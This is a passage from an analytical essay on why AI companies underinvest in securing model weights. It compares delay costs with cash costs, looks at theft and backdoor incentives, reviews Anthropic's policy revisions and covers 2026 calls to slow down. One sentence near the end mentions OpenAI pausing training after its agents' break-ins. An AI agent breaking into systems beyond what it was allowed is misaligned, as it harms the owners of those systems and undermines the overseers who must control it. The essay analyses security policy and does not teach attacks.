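Whether a company falls behind depends on the size of its lead as well as on the slowdown. A 2.2-month lag in research makes a company's models only about 0.9 months late if its computing power keeps growing on schedule. That delay would put a company with a two-week lead behind, but not one with a three-month lead. A slowdown of a few per cent could therefore be enough in a very close race, so the argument doesn't depend on one near the 50% that Brundage uses as an illustration.

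Falling behind may not be permanent, though. If the leading companies take turns releasing the best model, a company that releases each model a month late leaves a rival in first place for an extra month. It loses some customers, but it still takes the lead when its model comes out.

### Comparing delay with cash

According to press reports, Anthropic's revenue run rate (current revenue expressed as a yearly figure) rose by about $8 billion a month in the first seven months of 2026. If slower research delayed all of this growth by one month, the run rate at any point would be about $8 billion lower than it would have been, and the company would lose roughly $8 billion in revenue over a year.

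The $8 billion estimate is high because it assumes all growth depends on research speed. Some growth comes from new data centres, sales staff and customers finding more uses for the models they already have. The company also pays for the chips that serve its customers, so lost revenue isn't all lost profit. If half of the growth depends on research speed and the company keeps half of its revenue after serving costs, a month's delay costs $2 billion a year. But the loss could exceed $8 billion if customers who switch to a rival never come back.

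The table compares these figures with the cash cost of security. The salaries, the price of the facilities and the five-year period are illustrative.

| Cost | Assumptions | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Security team for SL4 | 100 people at $1 million each | 0.1 |
| One month's delay, high estimate | All growth depends on research speed | 8 |
| One month's delay, low estimate | Half of growth depends on it; half of revenue remains after serving costs | 2 |
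| SL5 facilities, full price | $30 billion over five years | 6 |
| SL5 facilities, extra cost of security only | $10 billion over five years | 2 |

Brundage is clearly right that cash matters less than speed in the case of the security team. On the high estimate, a lasting delay of about nine hours costs as much as all 100 people on the team. On the low estimate, the equivalent delay is a day and a half.

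At SL5, the security spending and the lost speed cost similar amounts. If Nevo's figure of tens of billions of dollars for full-scale facilities means $30 billion over five years, the facilities cost $6 billion a year. The 0.9-month delay costs between $1.8 billion and $7.2 billion. Spending on this scale is significant even for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. A smaller developer couldn't pay that much, so it would be held back by a lack of money before lost speed became the main problem.

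However, the full price is more than security would cost a company. Nevo proposes that the government own the facilities and run them in partnership with private companies, as it does with the Department of Energy's laboratories. The price also seems to cover whole data centres, some of which companies would have built anyway. Nevo doesn't say how much of his figure is for security, but if an ordinary site would cost $20 billion, security would add only the remaining $10 billion.

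The two costs also overlap, because a company can avoid part of the delay by paying for more reviewers and chips.

### Other explanations for weak security

The simplest alternative explanation is that companies can't buy SL5 at any price. In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving it was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic still cited this judgement in February 2026. One missing piece is confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted or isolated while a chip processes it. Brundage wrote in 2025 that the available versions couldn't handle production-size models and that nobody had tested them enough to trust them against serious attackers.

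No company has SL5 today because the technology is missing, but that doesn't explain why companies haven't done more to develop it. RAND says it avoided measures that need novel research or might not be feasible, so much of the remaining work is engineering that someone could pay for. Some companies have begun working toward higher security. Anthropic (2026), for example, reported in April that it had launched its "moonshot" projects, which explore unconventional ways to make security much stronger.

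Nevo gives a different reason, which is that much of the harm from a theft or sabotage falls on other people. If a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, the developer's profits don't suffer in peacetime. Suppose a theft would cost the company $5 billion and everyone else $45 billion, and strict security lowers the chance of theft by 10 percentage points a year. The company saves an expected $0.5 billion a year and everyone else saves $4.5 billion. If delays from the security cost the company $2 billion a year, it will refuse the security even though society as a whole would gain.

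In this example, the company refuses because the delay is long and because the company itself would benefit little. A government could change the decision by reducing the delay or by making the company pay for more of the harm. So Nevo's explanation is compatible with Brundage's, but it suggests that lost speed isn't the only thing holding companies back.

Nevo reports that Google DeepMind's 2025 plan would protect models only to SL2, even if they substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Anthropic found stronger protection manageable, so fear of losing speed probably doesn't fully explain DeepMind's choice. The perceived benefits of security also seem to matter. Anthropic began its April 2026 security effort once it expected well-resourced attackers to go after its Mythos model.

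Companies may also worry that strict rules would drive researchers away. According to Brundage, employees get annoyed even by fairly standard requests, such as using a company phone. Losing researchers would slow a company down and also help the competitor they join. If labour and compute have equal weight in research output, a company that loses 5% of its researchers loses about 2.5% of its output. If they all join a rival of the same size, the rival's output rises by about 2.5%, so the gap between the two companies is about twice the first company's loss. Higher pay might keep some of these researchers, in which case the company would lose money rather than speed.

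A company may also think that protecting weights isn't the best use of its security staff. The Anthropic employee worried that focusing on the weights and on limiting outgoing data had left too little effort for ordinary security work, which helps against many kinds of attack. On this view, a company could spend more on security without getting much closer to SL4.

### The sceptic who expects nobody to adopt isolation

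In an online discussion of RAND's security levels, a former security practitioner predicted that nobody would ever adopt the SL5 measures, because either the isolated network or the restrictions on suppliers would be enough to make them unacceptable. The commenter also doubted that even these measures could protect a file in regular use for two years against the kind of operation that SL5 is supposed to stop.

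The commenter based this prediction on experience with clients who had asked for a certain level of assurance, heard what it would take and refused to do it. They usually then built something much weaker and treated it as equivalent. The wording of RAND's SL5 benchmark reminded the commenter of this, because it calls for a "completely isolated network" and also for strict limits on that network's external connections.

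The prediction has held so far, but organisations do accept extreme security measures for some things. Brundage points to nuclear weapons, which governments protect from theft while keeping them ready for use, and to the private keys that underpin secure internet connections, some of which would be worth billions of dollars to a thief. Neither closely resembles model weights, because researchers experiment with weights every day, while a weapon mostly sits in storage and a key does the same simple job each time. AI companies also have to release better models every few months to keep their customers, a pressure that governments don't face with weapons.

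The commenter's experience is a reason to doubt that companies will adopt isolation voluntarily. It doesn't show that lost speed would be what stops them, because the commenter doesn't say whether clients refused because of money, delay or inconvenience.

### When a thief takes the lead away

Brundage treats speed as a way to stay ahead, but a company that gains a lead through speed can lose it if its model is stolen. AI Lab Watch argues that if someone can immediately steal an AI system that greatly speeds up AI research, its developer can't put much effort into safety without falling behind.

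Suppose a company is L months ahead of a developer that might receive its stolen weights, and that a theft would reduce this lead to zero. Strict security costs the company g months and lowers the chance of theft from p to p′. It increases the expected lead if

g < L × (p − p′) / (1 − p′)

Suppose the lead is nine months and security lowers the chance of theft from 30% to 5%. Security is then worthwhile if it delays research by less than about 2.4 months. With the earlier figure of a 0.9-month delay, the expected lead rises from 6.3 months to 7.7. If the lead is only two months, the delay must be less than about half a month for security to be worthwhile.

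This reasoning applies to a foreign developer whose government might steal the weights for it. A US company's closest competitor is probably another US company, which is unlikely to receive stolen weights. Strict security would reduce a two-month lead over that competitor to 1.1 months, whether or not anyone would have stolen the weights. It can therefore weaken the company's competitive position even when it strengthens the country's.

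A theft may also leave part of the lead intact. The thief still needs chips to run the model, and Brundage thinks computing power accounts for much of the US lead. The developer can then move ahead again with its next model. This will be harder once models do much of the research, because the thief's research will speed up too. AI Lab Watch guesses that an AI system that helps as much as making employees ten times faster would triple the overall pace of progress. At that pace, a thief who got the model a year early would make three years' worth of progress in that year. The case for accepting some delay therefore grows stronger as models improve.

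### Why a shared slowdown deters less

If every competitor slows down by 0.9 months, the gaps between them stay the same. Each company still loses something because its products arrive later, but it doesn't lose customers to a faster rival.

Suppose $6 billion of the $8 billion cost of a month's delay comes from customers who switch to a competitor, and the other $2 billion from sales that would have happened sooner. A company that slows down alone loses the full $8 billion, but it loses only $2 billion if a rule slows its competitors too. If strict security prevents an expected $4 billion in theft losses, the company will refuse to adopt it alone but could support a rule for everyone. The split is invented, but the conclusion holds whenever much of the loss comes from customers switching to rivals that don't slow down.

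A common rule could also reduce how much security companies need. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends matching security to the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside the regime wouldn't have to defend their weights against each other. If a large state joined the regime, the remaining attackers might be much weaker, though a company would need good reason to trust that state.

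Companies would first have to know that their competitors were following the rule. AI Lab Watch points out that a company can't simply demonstrate its level of security, so others will reasonably suspect it of cutting corners. Outside inspectors could help, but they would need access to some of a company's most sensitive systems. Anthropic suggests that third parties should eventually oversee all relevant frontier developers, and that countries should harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. In the meantime, standards bodies or auditors could enforce voluntary rules.

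A rule that covers only US companies would still let foreign competitors catch up a little. On the numbers above, this would be acceptable with a nine-month lead, because the protection from theft is worth more than the 0.9 months lost, but not with a very short lead.

The Anthropic employee argues that some companies would not slow down even if their rivals did, because they would use the pause to get ahead. The employee therefore rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. On this view, such companies would break a voluntary agreement as soon as it became inconvenient, so only enforceable rules would work.

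### What companies have promised to do alone

Anthropic's policy shows how a company's promises can change as stricter requirements approach. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safety and security measures that keep the risk acceptable. Under an escape clause that AI Lab Watch quotes, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a competitor passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, but it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

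Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced this arrangement on 24 February 2026. The company now separates what it plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. According to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy had presented some of those recommendations as commitments that Anthropic would meet alone.

Weight security is a good example of the split. In version 3.4, effective from July, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. In the weapons case, Anthropic itself plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and apply them to more uses. For automated research, it plans the moonshot security projects and a system of logs covering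 all critical development work, but it doesn't promise SL4.

Anthropic does make some promises that depend on its competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that pass its threshold for automated AI research, except in the third row:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
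| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, have contained the risk | To match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close behind and less careful | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

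The last row is the situation Brundage describes, though it isn't one of Anthropic's listed scenarios. Anthropic promises to delay only when it is well ahead or its competitors are equally careful, as one would expect if falling behind is the main deterrent. If money were the main obstacle, Anthropic would have more reason to tie its promises to its revenue than to its lead.

Anthropic gives a different reason for worrying about its position, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. A company that mainly wanted to protect its revenue could say the same thing, so it's unclear from the policy how much each motive matters. The promises also cover all catastrophic risks, not just theft. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic blamed the lack of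 collective action, but also the political climate, unclear evidence of danger and the difficulty of the higher security levels.

The change may also have made such promises less credible. Zvi says it broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The Anthropic employee defends it partly by arguing that the old policy distorted judgement. Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down alone if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, so there was enormous pressure to conclude that models hadn't crossed them. If so, a strict promise to act alone can weaken the assessments meant to trigger that action.

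Other companies have made similar exceptions. AI Lab Watch quotes versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies that predate Anthropic's rewrite. OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if it confirmed that a competitor had released a comparably dangerous system without them. OpenAI would have to say so publicly, judge that relaxing them didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind called its measures recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

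### The calls to slow down in September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of frontier development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Both were talking about slowing down together. A leader who asks competitors to slow down as well probably still thinks that doing so alone would hurt their company, so although the calls suggest some willingness to lose speed, they support the premise about competition more than they weaken it. The competition also continues as long as some companies don't join, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

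The pauses earlier that summer are better evidence against a strong version of the premise. After its agents' break-ins, OpenAI paused some of its training without waiting for its competitors. Companies will evidently accept some delay alone when the danger is visible and has already embarrassed them. But a short pause slows research much less than permanent rules do, and a successful theft of weights might never become public.

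Amodei also proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. If these evaluators also check how each company protects its weights, companies could for the first time have some assurance that their competitors face the same delays.
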